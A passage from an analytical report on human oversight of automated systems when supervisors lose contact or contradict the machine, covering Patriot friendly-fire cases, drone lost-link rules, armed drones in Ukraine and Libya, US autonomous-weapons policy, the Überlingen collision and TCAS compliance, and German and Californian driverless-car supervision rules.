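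The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he had "low situational awareness" that his team couldn't correct. They also found that people at several levels could have prevented the accident. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025, but replacing him couldn't fix the IFF problem, which Navy officials told TWZ had affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in its ships' combat software and started 15 training initiatives.

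A more recent case is less useful as a test. On 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during the war with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six aircrew survived. Sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*), while New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* describes a Patriot missile as more likely. US congressional researchers list the losses as friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), but that classification doesn't establish whether a person or a machine misidentified the aircraft.

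### When the missile is real

People would also have died if slower approval had let a real missile through. The Defense Science Board rated Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is necessary against a large wave of missiles, because people who insist on checking each one would be overwhelmed.

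After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This moved approval from a local crew to a remote supervisor. Hawley notes that there is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much the new rule would have weakened the defence against them.

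A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why a crew might reasonably fire despite serious doubts. Suppose a real missile would kill ten people if the crew held its fire, and a mistaken launch would kill two. Let p be the probability that the missile is real. If the crew must decide at once, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when:

10p > 2(1 − p), or p > 17%

Crews should therefore fire even if the alert is more likely to be false than true, and telling crews to "be more careful" wouldn't change that.

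Now suppose the crew can wait 20 seconds and then fire if the track still looks hostile. The wait exposes 80% of false alerts, as a change in the Tornado's flight path might have done, but lets an extra 5% of real missiles through. Compared with firing at once, waiting saves 0.8 × 2 × (1 − p) lives and costs 0.05 × 10 × p. It is better when:

1.6(1 − p) > 0.5p, or p < 76%

If many missiles are arriving and the same delay lets an extra 50% of them through, waiting is better only when p is below 24%. A fixed rule to fire early or to wait for approval will therefore sometimes be wrong. The best choice depends on how likely the alert is to be true, and a crew cut off from the wider air picture can't estimate that well.

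Better information changes the crew's decision without using up the time it has to decide. If p is 50%, the crew in this example should wait 20 seconds before firing. If its screen shows a friendly aircraft returning along that route and p falls to 2%, it should hold its fire. The crew needs a working data link to get this information, but the link can supply it before the alert, so nobody has to request it during the critical minute.

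Some other protections don't need a link when the crew must decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry wanted every aircraft's IFF checked after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Battery crews can load the right codes before they start work. Engineers can narrow the criteria for identifying a hostile missile, but the system might then fail to recognise one that nobody expected the enemy to have.

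## Armed and civil drones that lose their radio link

A drone's operator usually depends on a radio link, unlike a Patriot crew, which sits beside its controls. Hills and buildings block the signal, distance weakens it, and in a war the enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. A drone that loses its link in flight can't stop and wait as a Mars rover does.

Civil operators decide before take-off what the aircraft will do if the link fails. In some armed forces, operators now make the more serious decision of choosing a target while the link still works, and software on the drone can finish the attack after the link is lost.

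### Hold, return or land

A drone normally treats the link as lost after a set time without a signal, often a few seconds. It then takes a fallback action that the manufacturer or operator has chosen:

| Fallback action | When it works well | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position by hovering or circling | The interruption is short | The battery drains and the link may not return |
| Return to the launch point | The route is clear and the battery is sufficient | A headwind, a new obstacle, or a launch point that has moved, such as a boat |
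| Land where it is | The ground below is open | There may be water, a road or people below |
| Continue the planned route | Someone has already checked the whole route | Nobody can change the plan if conditions do |

Operators often combine these actions, so a drone holds for a while, then returns, and lands early if the battery runs low. The hold follows a waiting rule like the one in the Electric Elves example, except that the battery limits how long the drone can wait.

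Suppose a delivery drone is 7.2 kilometres from home with 15 minutes of battery left, and must land with three minutes in reserve. At 15 metres per second, the flight home takes eight minutes, so the drone can hold for up to four. A headwind of 4 metres per second lengthens the flight to almost 11 minutes and leaves about one minute for holding. If the operator had fixed the hold at four minutes before take-off, the drone would use nearly its whole reserve. Approving a rule, such as "leave in time to land with three minutes to spare", and letting the drone calculate when to leave from the wind and the battery is safer.

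A well-chosen lost-link procedure still fails if the aircraft's software doesn't carry it out. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight from a base in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its return procedure, and it flew about 37 kilometres and entered restricted airspace around Washington before operators regained control.

In the United States, a drone with a transponder can switch to code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that it has lost its link. The code doesn't show where the drone will go, so controllers need to know its lost-link route beforehand.

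### Rules for flights beyond sight

A drone flying out of its pilot's sight depends more heavily on its fallback action, because the pilot can't see what is around it. The ordinary US rules for small commercial drones, known as Part 107, require the pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. The pilot must also check that the control link works before take-off, and make sure that the aircraft won't unduly endanger anyone if it goes out of control for any reason.

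Companies that want to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight have needed individual permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) describes how this case-by-case system has held back commercial use. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would make these flights routine for operators that meet common standards. A company would be responsible for the operation, and its staff would oversee highly automated aircraft instead of steering them.

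Congress set a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version of the rule. A few days before the deadline, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the rule since 10 July. The 2025 proposal was still the latest public text.

The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. The exceptions include takeoffs and landings at airports and heliports, flights in busy controlled airspace, and flights over the most densely populated areas. According to Ray, many commenters found the arrangement complicated, and some questioned whether crewed aircraft should ever have to yield to drones.

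A lost link makes collisions harder to avoid. A drone with a suitable receiver can avoid an aircraft that broadcasts its position, even without help from the ground. If the aircraft broadcasts nothing, the drone needs another way to detect it, or the aircraft's pilot has to spot a small drone in time. AVweb adds that the US Government Accountability Office has since found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

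Under the European Union's general framework, Implementing Regulation 2019/947, drone flights beyond the pilot's sight normally fall into the "specific" category. The operator assesses the risks, including a lost link, and applies to the national aviation authority for authorisation. For some low-risk flights, the operator can instead declare that it will follow a standard scenario. One scenario allows flights over a controlled area of sparsely populated ground, up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two kilometres with airspace observers.

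Drones built for that scenario must warn the pilot when the link is likely to fail and again when it has failed. They must also have a reliable way to recover the link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to others. The EU rules don't prescribe a manoeuvre, much as the FDA lets each insulin pump manufacturer propose its own fallback dose. That seems right for aircraft as different as a hovering camera drone and a fixed-wing delivery plane, provided the authority examines the choice.

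### Jamming and the earlier decision in Ukraine

Civil fallback actions are designed for accidental link loss. In Ukraine, both sides jam each other's drones, and the link often fails near the target, where the operator needs it most. Many small attack drones send video to a pilot who steers them until impact. If such a drone turned back whenever it lost the signal, a jammer would protect every target within its range.

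Developers have responded by moving the operator's decision earlier. The operator selects a target while video is still coming through, and software on the drone then tracks that target in the camera image and completes the approach. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war now have software that takes control for the last 500 metres.

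A person still chooses the target, and the software doesn't attack until they have done so. But if the link then fails, the person can't withdraw the approval. Engineers also send plans to a Mars rover in advance, but the rocks around a rover don't move, and nobody gets hurt if the plan is out of date.

The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation in drones come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Bondar writes that autonomous navigation can raise the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A unit might then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

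The arithmetic is consistent, since a drone that succeeds 10–20% of the time needs five to ten attempts on average, and one that succeeds 70–80% of the time needs about 1.3 or 1.4. But the evidence is weak, because the figures seem to come from people who make or use these drones rather than from a published trial comparing similar missions with and without the software. Manufacturers have an interest in reporting high success rates, and soldiers may save the better drones for targets they expect to hit.

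The baseline hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a drone team in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20% and 30% when he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming. Two studies that count attempts differently could therefore report very different improvements from the same software.

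More importantly for human oversight, Bondar's success rates don't show what happened in the other cases. If 75 of 100 drones hit the chosen target, the other 25 might have crashed in empty fields, or some might have hit a civilian car. Judging whether operators can safely give approval early depends on what happened in those 25 cases, which matter less to the drones' military value.

Public information still doesn't always show how far people were involved in a particular attack, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A drone reported to be "AI-enabled" may have used software only to steady its final approach to a target that a person had picked.

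Both armies also counter jamming with drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt, so the operator can watch and change course until the end. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it doesn't suit every mission. Still, its wide use shows that jamming doesn't always force operators to make the decision earlier.

### When an approval goes out of date

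At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, a drone covers 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time, a person can walk nearly 30 metres. A civilian may approach the target, a soldier may try to surrender, or the software may start following another vehicle that passes in front of the camera.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one or that civilian harm would be excessive. An operator who has lost the link can no longer see the scene, so a change that should stop the attack may not become apparent to anyone.

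A simple calculation shows how quickly an approval can lose its value. Let r be the chance per second of a change that would have made the operator refuse. The probability of at least one such change within t seconds is:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

With invented rates of 1 in 1,000 per second for a quiet place and 1 in 100 for a busy one, the results are:

| Time since approval | Quiet place | Busy place |
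|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 2% | 18% |
| 1 minute | 6% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | 45% | Over 99% |
| 1 hour | 97% | Almost 100% |

To keep the probability below 5%, the approval would have to expire after 51 seconds in the quiet place and 5 seconds in the busy one. The formula somewhat overstates the danger because it also counts civilians who leave before the drone arrives. Even so, approving a 20-second approach to one visible vehicle is very different from approving an hour's search for any vehicle of that kind.

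Designers can attach four kinds of limit to an approval, and each works without a link:

| Limit | What it is meant to prevent | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An attack long after the operator last saw the scene | The scene can change within the permitted time |
| Area | An attack in a place nobody has checked | Jamming of satellite navigation can leave the drone unsure of its position |
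| Target type | An attack on something the operator never meant to include | The software may confuse similar objects or fall for a decoy |
| Abort by default | An attack that continues after the drone loses its target or reaches a limit | The armed drone still has to come down somewhere |

The Perseverance rover shrinks its permitted area as its position estimate becomes less certain, and an armed drone's area limit would need a similar margin. A larger search area also contains more civilian lookalikes. If there is one per square kilometre, a search within 500 metres of a point would cover about 0.8 of them on average, while a search within two kilometres would cover more than 12.

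Limiting a drone to a type of target can't replace an operator's choice of a particular target, which involves judging what it is and who is near it. An operator who approves "trucks of this model" has made neither judgment about the truck that the drone eventually finds.

Aborting whenever the link is lost gives the most protection against an outdated approval, but it lets the enemy stop the attack by jamming the link, which is the problem the software was supposed to solve. A narrower rule would let the drone continue towards the target the operator chose and make it abort if the target disappears from view, the time runs out or the drone leaves its area. This keeps much of the benefit against jamming and never lets the drone pick another target, but it doesn't protect a soldier who surrenders in the last ten seconds.

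### The UN report on Libya

Weapons that search for their own targets make these problems more severe. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that such weapons may have attacked people there in 2020, when forces allied with Khalifa Haftar were retreating from the area around Tripoli under attack from the UN-recognised government.

The panel reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It said they needed no data connection between operator and munition, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Losing the link would not affect a weapon used this way. Its user would have approved a search without knowing which person or vehicle it would find.

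Many news reports presented this as the first time a machine had killed somebody autonomously, but the panel hadn't claimed that. Its sentence about the attacks listed ordinary remotely piloted drones as well as the Kargu-2, and it didn't identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, treated such a killing only as a possibility when he wrote about the report in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year.

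The manufacturer, STM, rejected the account. Its chief executive said the drone couldn't select a target and attack unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial and legal interest in saying so, but the panel's public evidence didn't refute it. The panel could document that the weapon was in Libya. Wreckage can establish that, but it doesn't normally show whether a person or the software chose the target.

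The report is therefore good evidence that the weapon was present but much weaker evidence of an autonomous attack. Such an attack would also be hard to review later, because a munition that destroys itself on impact destroys its onboard records too, and if it had no link, it sent no copy. Investigators would have to rely on the settings recorded before launch, which the user has little reason to hand over.

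Weapons that search for targets without a data link have existed for decades. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and attacks radars it detects. A radar emits a distinctive signal and is usually a military object, so approving attacks on radars in advance is less risky than approving attacks on people or trucks. It still carries some risk, because a radar may have been placed next to a school.

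### Directive 3000.09 on lost communications

US policy, in Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and "autonomous" if it can select and engage targets without further intervention. The operator can select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

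Under these definitions, a drone that homes in on the vehicle its operator picked is semi-autonomous, even if it loses its link on the way. The Kargu-2, as the UN panel described it, would be autonomous.

The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had an explicit rule for lost links. The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), leaves that rule out and tightens others:

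| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and engage new targets | No equivalent sentence |
| Limits on an engagement | The timeframe that commanders and operators intend | The intended timeframe and geographic area, plus other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon can't stay within the limits | It must end the engagement or "seek" more input from an operator before continuing | It must end the engagement or "obtain" more input before continuing |

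The missing sentence probably changes less than it seems to. A weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as having an autonomous mode under the 2023 definitions, so senior officials would normally have to approve it before development and again before use. Senior officials could also approve weapons that fell outside the 2012 rule.

Still, the old wording was useful because it named a condition that engineers could test by cutting the link and checking that the weapon doesn't pick a new target. The 2023 version reaches much the same result through its definitions, where readers can more easily miss it. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and it requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures.

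The change from "seek" to "obtain" may matter more on a jammed battlefield. A weapon can seek input over a dead link by sending a request that nobody receives, but it can't obtain any. Under the 2023 wording, it must therefore end the engagement if it has run out of time or left its area. Within those limits, the operator's earlier approval remains valid even though the link is down.

The directive's category of "operator-supervised" weapons is hard to apply to a weapon that loses its link. An operator must be able to stop such a weapon before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails. A distant operator can't do this while the link is jammed, so the weapon would need someone with local controls or would have to stop by itself. Some of these weapons are exempt from senior review, which makes a reliable way to stop them more important. The exemption covers weapons that protect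 staffed bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided that they select and engage only equipment and not people.

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons has never banned them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that it didn't require a human in the loop either. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the new version made no radical change and was an inadequate response to the dangers.

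On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. In late July, Just Security described the update as pending and said it should clarify terms that people routinely confuse. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the latest available.

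In April 2026, the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says that current practice keeps a human in the loop, but that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

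Both statements can be true, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described the present. But human monitoring puts a person on the loop, and jamming removes that person's power to intervene. If the Pentagon adopts this model for drones, the update to Directive 3000.09 will need a clear rule for what happens when monitoring stops. Restoring the 2012 sentence and extending it to supervised weapons would be a reasonable start.

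### The Geneva negotiations

National policies bind only the countries that adopt them. States have discussed international rules for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Beforehand, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

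Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This position may be compatible with Ukraine's dependence on drones to defend itself, because a protocol could restrict weapons that search for their own targets and still allow software to finish an attack that an operator has approved.

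The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty built on that kind of distinction. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has called since 2021 for limits on target types, duration, area and scale, and for human supervision with the ability to intervene in time. Supervision and timely intervention are the hardest of these requirements to meet when the enemy jams the link. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wants a ban on weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

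Opponents of a treaty have generally argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. That law applies to them, but it doesn't set a maximum search time or specify what a weapon must do when its operator loses contact. In a 2018 working paper, the United States also argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. This is plausible for software that keeps a drone on the target its operator picked, but much less convincing for a weapon that searches a wide area after its user has stopped receiving information about that area.

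A more difficult objection is that compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles or landmines, but the same drone might finish an approach to a chosen target or look for its own targets, depending on its software. A treaty could require states to keep records of settings and approvals, though an army at war is unlikely to show them to its enemy. The rules may still influence training, procurement and later prosecutions even if nobody can verify compliance.

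*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the conference compromised by giving a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted a missed opportunity.

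The experts can build on elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference, though they haven't settled whether it would be legally binding. Their 2023 consensus report also mentioned limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of an operation.

Russia made even the compromise difficult. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, and that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a process outside the convention. Such a process would probably have wide support. In October, a call for negotiations had won the backing of 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

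The treaties banning landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) each gained more than 100 members, but Russia and the United States joined neither. In 2025, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because of the Russian threat. A drone treaty without Russia could come under the same pressure, especially if its members had to abort attacks when their radio links were jammed and their enemy did not.

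## Rules for when the remote supervisor is absent, late or contradicted

States still disagree about what an armed drone must do when its operator loses contact. Regulators already have different rules for passenger aircraft, driverless cars and industrial machines. Airline pilots must follow an onboard collision-avoidance device even if an air traffic controller contradicts it. In Germany, a driverless car must stop by itself if its radio link breaks. California requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. From January 2027, some machines in the EU may not run unless a person can supervise them.

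### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on the two planes died. The airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and the cargo plane from Bergamo to Brussels. They had both been at about 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed at right angles, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

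BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, describes how little help the controller had. He was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. He had to cover two workstations and two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus took up much of his attention. Technicians were working on the radar system, so his screens didn't show the visual warning that would have alerted him two and a half minutes before the collision, and he didn't know it was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him, but the lines were down.

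Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and needs no contact with the ground. It first warns the crew about traffic and then, if the danger grows, issues a "resolution advisory", such as an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and uses no machine learning. In 2002 the pilot carried out the manoeuvre by hand.

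| Time (UTC) | Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend; TCAS instructs it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 33 | A copilot on the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb; the pilot in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
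| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats his order and describes the Boeing as being on the wrong side |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller gave his order at least a minute too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. According to the BFU, the order would still have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

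TCAS would have worked too if both crews had followed it. Its designers assume that a pilot takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach 1,500 feet per minute. On those assumptions, each aircraft could have climbed or descended about 740 feet in the 36 seconds available, so they would have passed nearly 1,500 feet apart. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

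The Tupolev crew's rules didn't settle whether to obey the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. The airline's manual described correctly following controllers' instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. Under international procedures, pilots were to use their best judgement. The investigators counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident.

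### Why pilots must follow the onboard advice

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. ICAO changed its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now respond to a resolution advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. FOCA's *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation office, confirms that the duty applies even when the advisory contradicts air traffic control.

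A pilot has about five seconds to act on an instruction from TCAS, the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, and doesn't need permission from the ground, so losing contact with the controller doesn't affect the manoeuvre. TCAS does depend on a link to the other aircraft, however, and can't detect one whose transponder isn't working.

The strongest reason for this priority is that the two devices coordinate, selecting opposite directions within moments, while a controller speaks to one crew at a time. The Zurich controller's first order to descend took almost eight seconds to say, and the aircraft were closing at about 365 metres per second. He got no automatic notice that TCAS had issued instructions, and his radar screen couldn't have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU doubted that he could have worked out a safe order in the time left.

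A pilot who disobeys TCAS also endangers the crew that complies. TCAS can reverse its instructions if one aircraft goes the wrong way, but the version in use in 2002 did so only after the aircraft had crossed altitudes and were more than 100 feet apart vertically. The Boeing and the Tupolev never met that condition because they descended at almost the same altitude. A later version, now mandatory in Europe, has better reversal logic.

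### How often pilots comply

Two decades later, pilots still often responded incorrectly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe.

The results depend on how strict the measure of compliance is. The first method checked whether the aircraft had reached the required climb or descent rate after eight seconds. This is slightly unfair, because a pilot in level flight who takes five seconds to react and then accelerates as expected needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, and so misses the limit by 0.1 seconds. The second method allowed for this.

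| Assessment | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict method: followed correctly | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| With allowance for reaction time: followed correctly | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| With allowance for reaction time: right direction, but too slow or too weak | 31.4% | 28.4% |

By the second method, more than 80% of crews were at least moving in the right direction. Outright disobedience also seems rarer than early reports suggested. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a warning from the controllers' federation IFATCA, repeated EUROCONTROL's first finding that 34% of responses went the opposite way. The later edition cautions that the strict method may overcount these. By the second method, about 5% of responses to instructions to climb or descend went the opposite way.

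That is still one in 20, and by either method at most 33% of responses to those instructions were correct. Most cases were less dangerous than Überlingen, since only one of the two aircraft received an advisory in 84% of encounters. The radar data couldn't show why pilots responded badly. In an earlier *TCAS RA Survey* covering the five years to 2017, about 15% of pilots who had received an advisory reported being involved in a case where the crew didn't follow one properly.

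TCAS can also be unavailable. Michalski and Drozdowski found that over 14 days, 1.4% of airline flights had no working TCAS and another 0.6% had it in a mode that warns of traffic but never gives instructions. The crew may not notice the second problem, because the display still shows nearby aircraft. Aviation treats TCAS as very important, but doesn't ground every aircraft as soon as it fails. Airlines may usually fly with a broken unit for up to ten days in Europe, or three in German airspace.

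One response is to give the pilot less to do. Airbus offers one function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitors it, and another that reduces advisories in crowded airspace. The airline association IATA planned to add EUROCONTROL's second measure to its data-sharing system in 2025 so airlines could track their own crews. Better training may help, but pilots will probably never comply perfectly with a rule that depends on their acting correctly within five seconds while startled.

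### Germany: the car proposes and a supervisor releases

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect in July 2021 and lets cars operate without a driver in approved areas. Each car must have a "technical supervisor", a person who can approve certain manoeuvres and switch off autonomous driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the journey continuously.

Suppose a parked van blocks the lane beside a solid white line. The car could pass it only by crossing the line, which traffic law forbids. The act sets out these steps:

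1. The car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, which the act defines as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor and sends the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor releases the manoeuvre if the data are good enough and it wouldn't endanger traffic.
4. The car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

During the San Francisco blackout, some Waymo cars stopped at junctions and waited there for an answer. A car that follows the German sequence finds the safest available place before it asks, so a slow answer does less harm. On a narrow street, though, that place may still be the traffic lane.

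If the car can't manage for some other reason, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre. The car must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, reject it and go to a minimal risk condition. The supervisor can always switch off autonomous driving, which also makes the car stop safely, but the act gives them no power to override the car's rejection. This protects people from a careless or badly informed supervisor if the car detects the danger.

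The act also requires the manufacturer to provide a sufficiently stable and secure radio connection. If the connection breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It may not continue its journey unsupervised, even on an empty road where it would need no help.

Engineers still have to decide how long a gap in the connection must last before the car treats it as lost. Suppose a car drives for 12 hours a day and its connection drops for two seconds every ten minutes, plus one longer outage a day. If it stopped for every gap, it would stop 73 times a day. If it tolerated gaps of up to ten seconds, it would stop once a day, but at 50 km/h it would travel 139 metres before reacting to the longer outage. This delay seems acceptable if the car can drive safely alone for those ten seconds, which the act requires.

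The act sets no deadline in seconds for the supervisor. The car must leave enough time when it signals that a decision is needed, and the supervisor must contact any passengers without delay once the car has stopped. The act also does not limit how many cars one person may supervise. A company could therefore comply on an ordinary day but have too few supervisors when hundreds of cars need decisions at the same time.

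Investigators would at least have better records of such an event. The car's keeper must store when supervisors released manoeuvres and details of the connection, such as latency and bandwidth. Investigators could use these records to tell a network failure from a shortage of staff, which outsiders still can't do for the San Francisco blackout.

### California: a person within 30 seconds

California's best-known time limit concerns people outside the car. The legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024 after San Francisco's public safety officials complained about robotaxis. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains how the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) turned the law into detailed rules.

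Since 1 July 2026, a company must staff an emergency telephone line whenever its vehicles are on public roads. Emergency officials must be able to reach a remote worker within 30 seconds, either by phone or through a two-way voice device on the vehicle. That worker must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle, which presumably rules out someone who only takes messages.

The rule gives companies a reason to keep spare staff. If six dispatchers call at once and only five workers are available, the sixth caller waits about three minutes, the length of one call. The company needs a sixth worker to comply, even if that person has little to do most of the year.

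The regulations also require remote staff to be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow first responders' instructions. If the vehicle has an override system, staff must be able to help responders use it. Emergency officials can send a message telling a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and AB 1777 gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly.

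When a first responder's instructions conflict with the company's plans at an emergency scene, the responder's instructions take priority, which makes sense because a firefighter beside the car knows where the hoses and ambulances need to go. But the company still has to carry out the instructions over its own link unless responders can move the vehicle themselves.

The DMV's rules cover both remote driving and remote assistance, which includes giving the vehicle a new goal or telling it to fall back to a minimal risk condition. Remote drivers and assistants need training and a valid driving licence, which can be foreign. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The rules set no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles, which is hard to justify because a tired person can make the same mistake with a car.

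A manufacturer must describe how the vehicle will reach a minimal risk condition if the vehicle itself fails, and how it will make a controlled stop if the automated system has failed too badly to reach that condition. This leaves companies more freedom than the German act does. The 30-second limit applies only to emergency officials, and the Assembly's overview lists no equivalent limit for a car waiting for its own remote assistant.

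New reporting rules may not cover those waits either. Companies must report each "vehicle immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether several of the company's vehicles stopped at once. But a stop counts only if it happens in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then leaves after a remote assistant answers apparently wouldn't count, and neither would most of Waymo's stops in the blackout.

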